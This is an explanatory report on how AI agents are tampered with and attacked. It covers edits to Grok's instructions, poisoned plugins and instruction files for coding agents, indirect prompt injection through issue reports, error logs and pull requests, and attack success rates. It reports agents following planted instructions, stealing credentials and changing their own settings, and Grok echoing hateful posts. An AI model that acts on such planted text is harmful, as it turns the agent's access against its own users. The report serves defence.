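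In February 2025, users found that Grok's standing instructions told it to ignore sources accusing Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a cofounder of xAI, said an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, believing it would help (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed it after people pointed it out. Users could find the line because xAI let them see the instructions, and Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working. He also said that code reviewers had missed the change, according to eWeek.

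The second change was made at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. For some hours afterwards, Grok brought up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions, including one about a baseball player's statistics. xAI said that an unauthorised modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes a post in which the company admitted that somebody had circumvented its review process for such edits. xAI promised further checks on employees' changes to Grok's instructions. Newsday reports that it also began publishing the instructions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, so that the public could comment on every change. Engadget's *Grok kept talking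 about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* notes that the company did not say what had happened to the people responsible.

In July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update late on 7 July to code that feeds into the bot. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the company's explanation at length. The update unexpectedly restored discarded instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, until xAI switched the bot off. xAI's staff then ran experiments to identify the lines responsible. One told Grok not to fear offending people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging. Together they led Grok to echo hateful posts that it should have challenged or refused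 to answer.

Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" in a letter to members of Congress that Jewish Insider obtained. Lim wrote that nobody had altered the model's weights or training data and that other services using the same model were unaffected. If so, a few restored sentences were enough to override the model's training.

The "bug" explanation is incomplete, however. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that over the preceding holiday weekend xAI had deliberately changed Grok's public instructions to tell it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. One of the revived lines pushed Grok in the same direction, and it is unclear from xAI's account how much each contributed.

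### Unauthorised edits and mistaken ones

Whether the owner approved an edit is separate from whether the edit did what the editor wanted. xAI says it did not approve the May edit. The edit's wording suggests that somebody wanted the result. The OpenAI researchers and the xAI engineers who released the July update were doing their jobs, but their edits had unintended effects. The February employee had enough access to change the instructions and got the intended effect, but had not asked for approval.

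Only unauthorised edits count as tampering, but an honest mistake gives a fair idea of what a hostile change to the same line could do. The distinction matters more when choosing a control, because removing a person's access prevents unauthorised edits by that person but not errors by someone whose job is to make edits. Testing can catch those errors if the tests cover the part that changed.

Companies also have a reason to blame these incidents on one employee or a bug, since this draws attention away from the managers who decided how many people could change the instructions and what testing an update needed. Outsiders could read Grok's published instructions, but they have to rely mostly on xAI's account for the rest.

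### Which control would have stopped which edit

The table shows how four controls apply to the cases, assuming that the reviewer is a second person who must approve a change before it takes effect.

| Case | Edit rights treated as rights to act | Separate runtimes | Two-person review | Change log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019 | No | No | Possibly | No |
| Grok, February 2025 | Possibly | No | Reviewers missed the change | Open instructions led to its removal |
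| Grok, May 2025 | Possibly | No | Yes, if nobody could bypass it | Only after the harm |
| Grok, July 2025 | No | No | Possibly | Only after the harm |
| Rogue Agent | Fewer possible attackers | Yes, for the other agents | Yes | Recorded updates but not the file replacement |
| Vertex AI, Agent Engine | Yes | No | Yes | Only after the harm |
| Vertex AI, Ray | Yes, if it covers the Viewer role | No | No, as there was no edit | No |

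A company that treats edit rights as rights to act gives them only to people it would trust with everything the agent can do. A developer who has no permissions in the invented company's finance system but can edit the original expense agent in effect holds all 4,100 of that agent's action-resource pairs, though an audit of only the developer's own account would count none of them. Under this rule, XM Cyber's Agent Engine route would give an attacker nothing new, because everyone able to update the agent would already have the company's permission to read the chats. To apply the rule, a company must know everything the agent can reach. In Rogue Agent, customers could see that a developer had rights over one chatbot, but not that its runtime served all the others.

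Separate runtimes would have confined Rogue Agent to the chatbot that the attacker could already edit, but that chatbot's customers would still have been exposed. Separation would make little difference in Agent Engine, because the edited agent's own credentials work across the project.

Two-person review is the most widely applicable of the four, but xAI's experience shows the risk of relying on it. A change got past the reviewers in February, and somebody bypassed them in May. Employees, like agents, can disregard an instruction, so the deployment system has to enforce review by refusing any change that lacks a second person's approval. With such a setting in Dialogflow CX, an attacker who hijacked a developer's account could have proposed a malicious Code Block but could not have run it.

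Enforcing review does not help if the reviewer looks at the wrong thing. The July update changed code and reactivated old, harmful sentences, which a reviewer reading only the changed lines might never have seen. Reviewing the complete instructions the model would receive, and testing the bot on hostile posts, would have been more useful. Lim maintained that xAI ran extensive evaluations before any update, so its existing tests either did not cover this path or did not catch the fault. The company has since added more tests. At OpenAI, it might have been enough to score one cheerful and one offensive continuation and check that the cheerful one earned the higher reward.

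Change logs can limit how long a harmful edit does damage and help investigators, though they do not prevent the edit. Varonis advises Dialogflow customers to look through past playbook updates for unusual users, network addresses and times of day, because Google's logs do not capture exactly what each update changed. A useful log keeps the old and new versions where neither the editor nor the agent can alter them. Somebody also has to review the changes. Members of the public did this for xAI's famous chatbot in February, but they cannot do it for an agent inside a company.

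Two-person review can delay urgent repairs. Grok's worst posts continued until xAI switched the bot off, and making an engineer wait for a colleague would have prolonged them. A company can reduce this delay by requiring two people to introduce a change but only one to stop the agent, much as OpenAI's researchers wanted any labeller to be able to halt training. Letting one person restore an earlier version is riskier, because the instructions that Grok received in July were also an earlier version. A single person should therefore be able to restore only a version that reviewers still consider safe.

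## Tampered packages, plugins and project files

Two-person review works on changes that a company's own staff propose. But much of a coding agent comes from outside suppliers, who decide what goes into the next version.

### How supplied parts reach an agent

Extensions are programs that run inside another program. AWS offers its coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, as an extension for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. Packages are bundles of reusable code that developers and their agents download from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python.

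Plugins add abilities to the agent itself. A typical plugin contains skills, which are text files with guidance for a particular kind of work, and settings that connect the agent to outside tools. *Malicious Skill Files and the Agent Plugins Supply Chain* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Microsoft, AWS and two other companies published a common plugin format in August, so a supplier can package one plugin for several agents.

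Coding agents also load instruction files from the folder they start in. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and Cursor, an editor with a built-in agent, look for a file named AGENTS.md. According to KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026), Claude Code has also read it since September if the folder has no instruction file in Claude's own format.

All these parts can run with the developer's access. *Plugin4Shell*, a report by AIR, a security company that runs its own plugin marketplace, explains that a coding agent has the same access as the employee using it, and that plugins inherit this access by default. Some plugins connect the agent to a server run by someone else. Red Hat (2026) warns that the server's operator can change what the server returns without changing the plugin, so no reviewer sees a change.

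Agents often follow the instructions in malicious skills. Vaughan summarises a test of 2,826 malicious skill files, in which the attacks succeeded about 96 percent of the time on Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, and 72 to 74 percent on Qwen Code. Malicious skills seem to be rare, though. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) cites an analysis of nearly 100,000 skills that confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600. A single attacker accounted for more than half of them.

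Trent also describes an intrusion that the security company Mandiant reported in September 2026. An attacker hijacked a software company's active session with an AI coding assistant, and the assistant recommended one poisoned PyPI package. Once installed, the package stole access tokens and source code. The attacker then released a worm, a malicious program that copies itself from victim to victim, and it spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories (folders that hold a project's code and its history).

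### Malicious code in an Amazon Q release

In July 2025, AWS released a version of its Amazon Q extension with an attacker's code in it. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) traces this to an overly permissive access token in the configuration of the service that built the extension. The attacker used the token to commit the code to the extension's public GitHub repository, and AWS's release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

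Customers who installed the update received the malicious code from AWS through the usual channel, so the attacker did not need access to any customer's machine.

A syntax error kept the code from working, and AWS says this prevented any change to its services or to customers' systems. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) gives a slightly different account, in which the code started when the extension launched but its call to Amazon Q's command-line program failed. The entry rates the severity at 5.1 out of 10. That is a fair score for code that failed, but a working version would have run on each developer's machine with that developer's permissions.

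AWS replaced the token, removed the malicious code and released version 1.85.0. It also withdrew version 1.84.0 and told customers to remove every copy, including any modified versions they had made. AWS's controls had not kept the code out of the release, and the second of the four conditions for harm went unmet only because the attacker had made a mistake.

In May 2026, a malicious editor extension collected secrets and access tokens from a developer's machine. Sophos reports that the attacker used stolen credentials to copy about 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. A criminal group called TeamPCP then offered the data for sale. Attackers can also reach a supplier's releases through the supplier's own AI agent, as in the 2026 compromise of the coding agent Cline.

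### When opening a folder starts a program

Developers have long known that installing a package may run its code. Opening a project can now run code too, because coding agents and modern editors don't just display the files. They also load the settings and instructions in the project's folder, and some settings name a program to start immediately. Teams use these settings to prepare every developer's machine in the same way, but an attacker who can add files to the project can use them to start a malicious program.

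Amazon Q Developer had a flaw of this kind, unrelated to the 2025 release. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) warns that commands in a malicious project folder could run automatically once the user opened the folder and agreed to trust it. The flaw affected Language Servers for AWS, a component of the Amazon Q plugins, in versions before 1.65.0. AWS recommends updating the plugins to releases that contain version 1.69.0 of the component, which also fixes a related flaw.

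In the same month, June 2026, attackers spreading the Miasma worm used the automatic start in tools that were working as designed. Miasma steals developers' credentials and uses them to alter further projects. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) analyses a commit of 5 June to Azure/durabletask, a Microsoft repository. The commit's description mentioned a code change, but the commit did not change the existing source code and instead added five files. One contained a program that stole credentials for GitHub, cloud services and other systems. The others were settings or instruction files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor and VS Code, each meant to start that program when a developer opened the project.

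Only the Cursor file depended on a model to follow a planted instruction, and the model might have refused. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, the harness would have started the malicious program at the beginning of a session, before the model could refuse. VS Code would have started it without an AI agent.

The commit carried the name of a contributor whose account attackers had used on 19 May, when they uploaded three malicious versions of Microsoft's durabletask package to PyPI within 35 minutes. Kurmi offers three explanations for the second attack. The stolen credentials may not have been fully replaced, the worm may have stolen new ones, or an attacker may have used another contributor's token and falsified the author's name. Git, the system that records changes to code, does not verify authors' names by default.

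### One altered repository and 73 disabled ones

Hours after the commit, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* lists them, and Kurmi confirmed that GitHub had blocked every one. Neither source showed that all 73 had been tampered with.

Several accounts still treat the two groups as one. The Hacker News (2026) reported 73 compromised projects, and NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* lists 73 repositories as "impacted" by the worm. Hill's *Microsoft Disables Dozens of GitHub Repos After Security Breach* is more careful, reporting malicious files in "at least one" repository. According to HaystackID, the security company SafeDep examined a compromise of five related repositories outside Microsoft in the same wave.

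| Repositories | What the number counts | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Microsoft repositories with a publicly analysed malicious commit from 5 June | Kurmi |
| 73 | Microsoft repositories that GitHub disabled | OpenSourceMalware, confirmed by Kurmi |
| 5 | Repositories outside Microsoft that SafeDep examined | HaystackID |
| More than 113 | Repositories infected in the wider campaign | Kurmi |

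More than one Microsoft repository may have been altered. Microsoft told The Hacker News that it had notified a small number of customers who might have downloaded content from "the affected repositories", but did not say how many repositories were affected. It described the removals as a precaution while it investigated "potential malicious content". The disabled repositories included Windows driver documentation and various sample applications, and OpenSourceMalware concluded from this spread that GitHub had not limited its action to one compromised team. Before Kurmi analyzed the commit, OpenSourceMalware also called the link to Miasma circumstantial. Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack* says Microsoft later restored all 73.

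The shutdown also broke some software deployments to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, because one of the disabled repositories contained a tool that companies use to automate them. More than 20 developers reported the problem on a Microsoft forum. People who depend on a widely used component need a fallback in case it is shut down in an emergency.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

The Miasma files were part of a project that developers might have chosen to download. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, published by the security company Forever Security in October 2026, describes an instruction file that belonged to no project. A customer's coding agent tried to install a known malicious npm package, and the company's researchers traced the request to an AGENTS.md file in the customer's Downloads folder. The agent was following this file, which looked like ordinary engineering notes.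 Forever Security says it blocked the installation before any code ran.

Nobody knew how the file had got there. The researchers showed that a web page could save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but David (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the real attacker may have used another route. David reports that the news site BleepingComputer tried the demonstration and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox saved files without asking by default, though they displayed a notification. Brave asked first. The attack also requires the user to start an agent in that folder.

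Forever Security then ran the attacker's file against Codex on an isolated virtual machine. David reports a success rate of more than 90 percent, mostly using a harmless program instead of the malicious package. The file made Codex change its own machine-wide settings, which would also have affected later sessions in other folders. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a different file, which exposed a login token in about half of their tests. They found Claude Code harder to mislead, but the two rates come from different attacks, so they are a poor way to compare the products.

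The company also says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. KIberblick notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures. Even if the figure is right, a customer company may be counted because of one employee.

Agents could ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder by default, with little inconvenience to users. Forever Security therefore goes too far when it argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because their agents are supposed to follow such files. Until agents ignore instruction files in that folder, David advises people never to start an agent there and to treat instruction files like code they are about to run.

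Malicious instruction files are hard to detect because they are ordinary text. Google Cloud reports that scanners for known malicious patterns often miss them. It uses an AI model to assess what the files would make an agent do. NVIDIA recommends monitoring a project's instruction file for unexpected changes. This works when a team has an approved version to compare against, but nobody had one for the file in the Downloads folder.

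### What hashes, pins, signatures and provenance records prove

Software can check whether a file matches its approved version by comparing their hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from each file's contents. The same file always produces the same hash, and changing a single letter produces a completely different one. AWS investigated version 1.84.0 of Amazon Q, found that it contained malicious code, and published its hash. The hash has 64 characters with 16 possible values each, which allows about 10⁷⁷ different hashes, so a customer whose copy produces the published hash can be practically certain of having the malicious version.

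A pin is a rule to install only one exact version, which developers usually identify by its hash. For a plugin, pinning should work like this:

1. A reviewer reads one version of the plugin.
2. The marketplace records that version's hash in its catalogue.
3. The agent downloads the plugin from the supplier's repository.
4. The agent checks the hash of what it received against the catalogue.
5. If the hashes differ, the agent refuses to install the plugin.

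Developers who don't use a pin often set their software to follow a branch or tag, a label that the supplier can move to different code. Users of the Azure deployment tool relied on such a label, and Kurmi recommends that they use pins instead. A pin would have stopped a hijacker from substituting new code, though it would not have kept the tool available when GitHub disabled the repository.

Pinning a plugin to one version also blocks fixes. Pinning the version of Amazon Q before 1.84.0 would have kept out the malicious code, but a company that had pinned 1.84.0 would have kept that code until somebody changed the pin. Pinning therefore requires someone to follow security notices and review new versions. It covers only the plugin's files, so the operator of a connected server can still change what the agent receives.

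A digital signature links a file to its publisher. The publisher keeps a private key secret and makes a matching public key available to anyone. To sign a release, the publisher's software calculates the file's hash and combines it with the private key to produce the signature. The user's software checks the signature against the file and the public key. A successful check proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly this file, but not that the signer was the key's rightful owner.

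The service that builds a release creates its provenance record by signing a statement that names the source code, the build process and the hash of the result. Someone who downloads the release can then check whether it came from the supplier's public repository.

Software that required a provenance record from Microsoft's build process could have rejected the malicious durabletask packages of 19 May. OpenSourceMalware reports that they had no matching release or build in Microsoft's repository because the attackers uploaded them directly to PyPI. A provenance record would not have helped with the malicious Amazon Q release, because the attacker's code passed through AWS's own repository and build service, and an accurate record would have listed both.

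### Pins that agents did not check

In September 2026, AIR disclosed that the coding agents Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI had skipped the comparison in step 4. They requested the pinned version of a plugin but did not check that the code they received was that version. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could make the agent install different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned. AIR named the flaw Plugin4Shell.

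The attack would work even if the marketplace's operators were honest and its reviewers careful. Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) lists three ways a repository could come under malicious control: its author turns malicious, someone steals a maintainer's account, or the repository changes owner. AIR's earlier research covered the takeover of 925 skills through their repositories, which affected 134,000 agents. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, according to Trent, so a harmless plugin could become malicious after installation without any action by the developer.

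Marketplaces could not fully solve the problem, because the agent handles the pin on the user's machine. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes the fix as one line of code that identifies the version the agent received and stops the installation unless it matches the pin.

AIR reported the flaw to all four vendors in June. Anthropic fixed it that month in Claude Code 2.1.179, and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0, which AIR confirmed in August. Microsoft had released no fix for Copilot when Constantin wrote on 21 September, and Digital Matters found no sign of one six days later. Google is retiring Gemini CLI and does not plan to fix the flaw there, so people who keep using it have reason to be especially careful about whose plugins they install.

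AIR has a commercial interest in the finding, and it uses its report to advertise that customers of its own marketplace were safe. But OpenAI's public changelog supports the technical claim, because it includes a new check of pinned plugin versions. Anthropic's release notes do not mention the fix, so a company that updates Claude Code only for announced security fixes would have had no reason to install it.

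### Why a valid signature can come with malicious code

On 1 June 2026, four days before the commit to Microsoft's repository, Miasma's operators poisoned 32 npm packages belonging to the software company Red Hat. Tenable's *What the Miasma campaign reveals about the new supply chain threat model* traces the attack to a stolen session cookie (a small file that keeps a person logged in) that had been on underground markets for seven weeks. NSFOCUS reports that the attackers hijacked the credentials that Red Hat's automated build system used to publish packages. As a result, the malicious packages carried signatures under SLSA, a widely used standard for provenance records.

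Those signatures could mislead users without being forged or broken, because they linked the packages to Red Hat's publishing process, which the attackers were using at the time. A user who checked them would have learned where the packages came from, but not whether the code was safe. Judging that requires examining the code or testing what it does.

Examining the source code may not be enough either. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a compiler with two hidden additions. The first makes it insert a backdoor whenever it compiles the program that checks users' passwords. The second makes it insert both additions whenever it compiles a new version of itself, even if the source code for that version contains neither.

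Once the altered compiler exists, its author can delete both additions from the source code. A reviewer who then reads every line of source for the compiler and the password program will find nothing wrong. But if someone compiles the clean source with the altered compiler, the new compiler will contain both additions again. Thompson concluded that people cannot fully trust code they did not create themselves, however closely they inspect its source.

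None of the checks in this chain can detect code that the compiler added during the build. The hash still matches the released file, the signature belongs to an honest company, and the provenance record correctly names the clean source code.

David A. Wheeler proposed a test for this in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2005). A tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler has no hidden additions and the build process always gives identical output for identical input, the final program should match the suspect compiler exactly, so any difference needs investigation. The tester no longer has to trust a single supplier, but must assume that the two suppliers' compilers do not contain the same hidden additions.

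Few companies could run such a test on every tool behind a coding agent. A poisoned model file is even harder to check, because its weights have no readable source code to compare them with. A company has to accept some parts that it cannot fully check, and the damage they can do depends on the permissions it gives the agent that uses them.

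## Instructions hidden in the data an agent reads

An attacker can steer an agent through the data it reads, without altering any plugins, settings or code. Writing an instruction in an email, a web page or an error report may be enough. Almost anyone can send text to a company, so the first condition for harm, that the instruction reaches the agent, is easy to meet. Much then depends on the second, that the agent acts on it.

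Prompt injection takes two forms. In direct injection, the attacker types the instruction to the agent, for instance in a public chat window. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the instruction in something the agent reads later, while working for somebody else. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a CV to make a recruiter's agent approve the application.

Indirect injection is more dangerous than direct injection for an agent with administrative privileges, because a job applicant who plants hidden instructions, for example, has no access to the recruiter's systems, but the recruiter's agent does. The attack can also work without a mistake by the user. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use hidden instructions to extract data without any action by the user.

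### Why the remedy for databases does not carry over

Web developers have dealt with a similar-looking attack for nearly 30 years. Programs query databases in a language called SQL. If a shop's website asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into an SQL command, an attacker can type SQL in place of a name, and the database will run it.

The remedy for SQL injection is the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the name and supplies the name separately. Because the command is already fixed, whatever the customer types can only be a value to look up.

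A language model has no such blank. It receives its whole context as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates

P(next token | all tokens so far)

A language model's output depends on everything in its context, trusted or not. A developer can put markers around a hotel receipt to label it as data, but the markers are also just tokens in the context. A well-trained model usually treats the marked text as data, but nothing guarantees that it will.

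David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (December 2025) that current models "simply do not enforce a security boundary" between instructions and data. Developers who expect an equivalent of the parameterised query may therefore trust a defence that only makes attacks less likely to succeed. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, such as Hardy's compiler, but he argues that they can only reduce how often a model is misled and how much damage follows.

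David C argues from how today's models work that there is "a good chance" nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. A different kind of model might one day keep instructions and data apart.

Somebody has to decide which text counts as an instruction. A customer's name is never a command, so a database can safely be designed never to run it. An expense agent, however, should follow some of the instructions it finds in documents. If the expense policy includes an instruction to flag hotel charges above the cap, the agent should follow it, because the employee wants it to. It should ignore the same sentence on a hotel receipt. The right response depends on who wrote the sentence and what the user asked for, and the wording may reveal neither.

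### From a public text box to a release of Cline

In February 2026, somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline, a coding agent, through npm. The company behind it had been using a second AI agent to sort problem reports from the public. Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026) gives this sequence:

1. On 21 December 2025, Cline set up the sorting agent, which was based on Claude. Any GitHub user could file a report, and the agent could run commands on the machine where it worked.
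2. The agent could not change Cline's source code. But it shared temporary storage with the nightly release process, which had access to Cline's publishing credentials. Someone who took over the agent could tamper with that storage and reach the credentials.
3. The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the weakness on 1 January. Cline did nothing about it until he made it public on 9 February, then removed the agent within 30 minutes.
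4. Cline began to replace its credentials. Its staff deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one.
5. On 17 February, somebody used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. It had one added install step, which put OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source program, on the user's machine.
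6. About eight hours later, Cline had published a clean version and revoked the token.

Cline does not say how many people downloaded the altered version. The security company Socket, in a report excerpted in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, put the program's normal downloads at around 90,000 a week. At that rate, there would be about 4,300 downloads in eight hours, so the common estimate of about 4,000 is plausible. Automated systems also download packages, so the number of people affected was probably lower.

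Cline confirms the first and last steps of this chain. It had exposed an agent with broad tool access to text from strangers, and an outsider later misused a publishing token that the same weakness had put at risk. For the steps in between, Cline's post-mortem describes only what an attacker could have done. The AI Incident Database also hedges, saying that an unknown actor "reportedly exploited" prompt injection, and Socket's headline calls the tampering with shared storage "suspected". Khan says he tested the injection on a copy of the project and did not openly test Cline's own.

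The inference is reasonable because the release came eight days after Khan's publication. Still, the case is better evidence that a company can leave such a path open than that someone used all of it.

The harm was small because of what the outsider chose to install; they could have used the same token to publish something far worse. Cline compared the release with the previous version and found every other program file identical, and it reports no access to user data.

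An audit of the sorting agent's own GitHub permissions would have found little to worry about. As with the shared runtime in Dialogflow CX, the danger came from a component that connected the agent to something more powerful. Cline has since removed the sorting agent, given up long-lived npm tokens, and stopped using shared storage in any process that handles publishing credentials. Its staff now test whether an old credential still works before they count it as replaced. Cline concluded that letting a model run commands while it reads untrusted text amounts to letting every GitHub user run them.

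### Error reports and proposed code changes

*New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents* (Muncaster, 2026) describes a finding from the summer of 2026 by Tenet Security, a company that specialises in protecting agents. Outsiders could get text to developers' agents through Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites send these reports with a key that is public by design, so an outsider can submit a false one. When a developer asked an agent to fix the reported errors, the agent could mistake the outsider's text for Sentry's own advice and act on it with the developer's full privileges.

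Tenet claims an 85 percent success rate in tests against more than 100 real targets, with agents that included Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. It also found 2,388 organisations with keys that an attacker could have used this way. Agents acted on the planted text even when instructed to ignore untrusted data. The developer had just told them to consult Sentry, which makes this less surprising.

In July, *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) described a similar problem on Microsoft's platform for managing software projects. The problem came from hidden text in a pull request, which is a proposed change to a project's code. The agent helping to review the change had the reviewer's permissions, so it could retrieve sensitive data that the person who proposed the change had no right to see.

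### Teaching a model whom to obey

AI companies train their models to rank the sources of instructions. OpenAI calls its ranking the instruction hierarchy and tests how well models follow it across three classes of message. Roughly, the developer's standing instructions outrank the user's request, and both outrank anything the agent reads in a document or tool result. During training, the model is given conversations in which these sources conflict and is rewarded for following the higher-ranked source and treating the other as information.

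Such training needs a steady supply of difficult attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) presents a model built to produce them, because the company's latest models had already reached top scores on the usual tests. GPT-Red learned through self-play, in which an attacker and a defender train against each other. The attacker is rewarded when an injection works, and the defender must resist it while still doing its job, so as each improves, the other's task gets harder. A model trained this way may still be weaker against a new kind of attacker than against the one it practised with.

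Filters, which work separately from this training, inspect incoming text before the agent reads it and block whatever looks like an injection. David C warns against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can keep rewording an instruction. A filter that is a language model can recognise more of these variations, but the attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

A stricter filter can also make an agent less useful, because it may block legitimate emails that look much like injections, such as one from the IT department telling staff to change their passwords. David C thinks some techniques help, such as clearly marking outside text as data, but he advises buyers to beware of any product whose seller claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

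### What the developers' tests show

The success rate of attacks on a model is hard to interpret without the setting and the number of attempts. VentureBeat reported both for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. None of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but 17.8 percent of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen.

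The table gives results for earlier Claude models. Anthropic's current leading model, Claude Fable 5.2, may do better or worse.

| Model | Setting | Attempts or scenarios | Attack success rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 attempts | 0% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen use, no added safeguards | 1 attempt | 17.8% | VentureBeat |
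| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen use, no added safeguards | 200 attempts | 78.6% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Screen use, with safeguards | 200 attempts | 57.1% | VentureBeat |
| Claude Fable 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.8% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan's injection benchmark | 15 attempts | 2.0% | The Decoder |
| Claude Opus 5 | Web browser | 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

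OpenAI reports separate figures for direct injection and for indirect injection, the kind an agent faces when it reads strangers' documents. The figures here predate OpenAI's current leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 percent of direct attacks by GPT-Red and on an average of 3.77 percent of indirect ones. In October, according to Cross, OpenAI gave GPT-6 Sol scores of 99.99 percent for resisting direct injection and 97.13 percent for resisting indirect injection, or failure rates of 0.01 and 2.87 percent.

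GPT-6 Sol's 2.87 percent and Fable 5's 2.8 percent are not comparable because the two companies used different attacks and scored them differently. Anthropic counts an attack as successful if any of 15 attempts works, while OpenAI reports a single overall score.

There is less evidence about Google's models. VentureBeat compared the developers' safety documents and found that Google had published no injection score for its Gemini 3 models. The security company PromptArmor has since tested Gemini 4 Carbon on office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades. PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark to have produced successful attacks on that model. This would be an impressive record for Gemini 4 Carbon, but PromptArmor benefits if people believe its benchmark is the hardest.

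Opus 5's result of zero vulnerable scenarios is encouraging, but 129 scenarios are too few to rule out a small failure rate. If 2.3 percent of all similar scenarios were vulnerable, a random sample of 129 would still contain none about one time in 20. Attackers also look for vulnerable scenarios instead of choosing at random.

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, organised a public competition that came closer to this situation. It involved 464 participants, 13 leading models and more than 272,000 attacks (Dziemian, 2026). To win, a participant had to make an agent carry out a harmful act and keep the user from noticing. Every model failed at least once. The paper, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes, so several of the developers helped to publish unfavourable results about their own models.

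Tenet's 85 percent is far above nearly every figure in the table, even though Opus 4.6 had let no attacks through in its coding test a few months earlier. Part of the gap may come from Tenet's interest in reporting a striking number. But the planted text in Tenet's test also resembled advice the user had asked for. A benchmark with few such attacks would miss this weakness, so a company should test its agent on the sources the agent will read in use.

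### How a small rate grows

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of another. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table applies this to GPT-6 Sol's indirect rate, treated as a rate per attempt, and to two lower rates.

| Success per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 100 attempts | After 1,000 attempts |
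|---|---|---|---|
| 2.87% | 25.3% | 94.6% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

At a success rate of 2.87 percent, an attacker needs 24 attempts for a better-than-even chance of succeeding at least once. A filter that halves the rate raises the number of attempts to 48, which is little trouble for someone who sends emails automatically. Cutting the rate to 0.01 percent raises the number to almost 7,000.

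The invented company's expense agent reads 400 receipts a month. If one in 100 contained planted text, the agent would face four attempts a month. If each attempt has a 2.87 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 11 percent in the first month and 75 percent over a year. An agent that saves planted text in its memory may face the same attempt again in later sessions.

Real results differ from the formula's predictions, sometimes widely. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for strong attacks after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The next table compares these rates with two calculations, the second of which drops the assumption that every target is equally vulnerable.

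| Attempts | Reported for Opus 4.5 | All targets equally vulnerable | 63% of targets vulnerable, 37% immune |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% | 34.0% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99.2% | 63.0% |

The simple formula is roughly right for 10 attempts and badly wrong for 100. The last column assumes that each attempt succeeds 7.46 percent of the time on a vulnerable target and never on the others. This fits all three results closely, but two of its numbers could be adjusted to match them. Real targets probably also differ by degree in how vulnerable they are.

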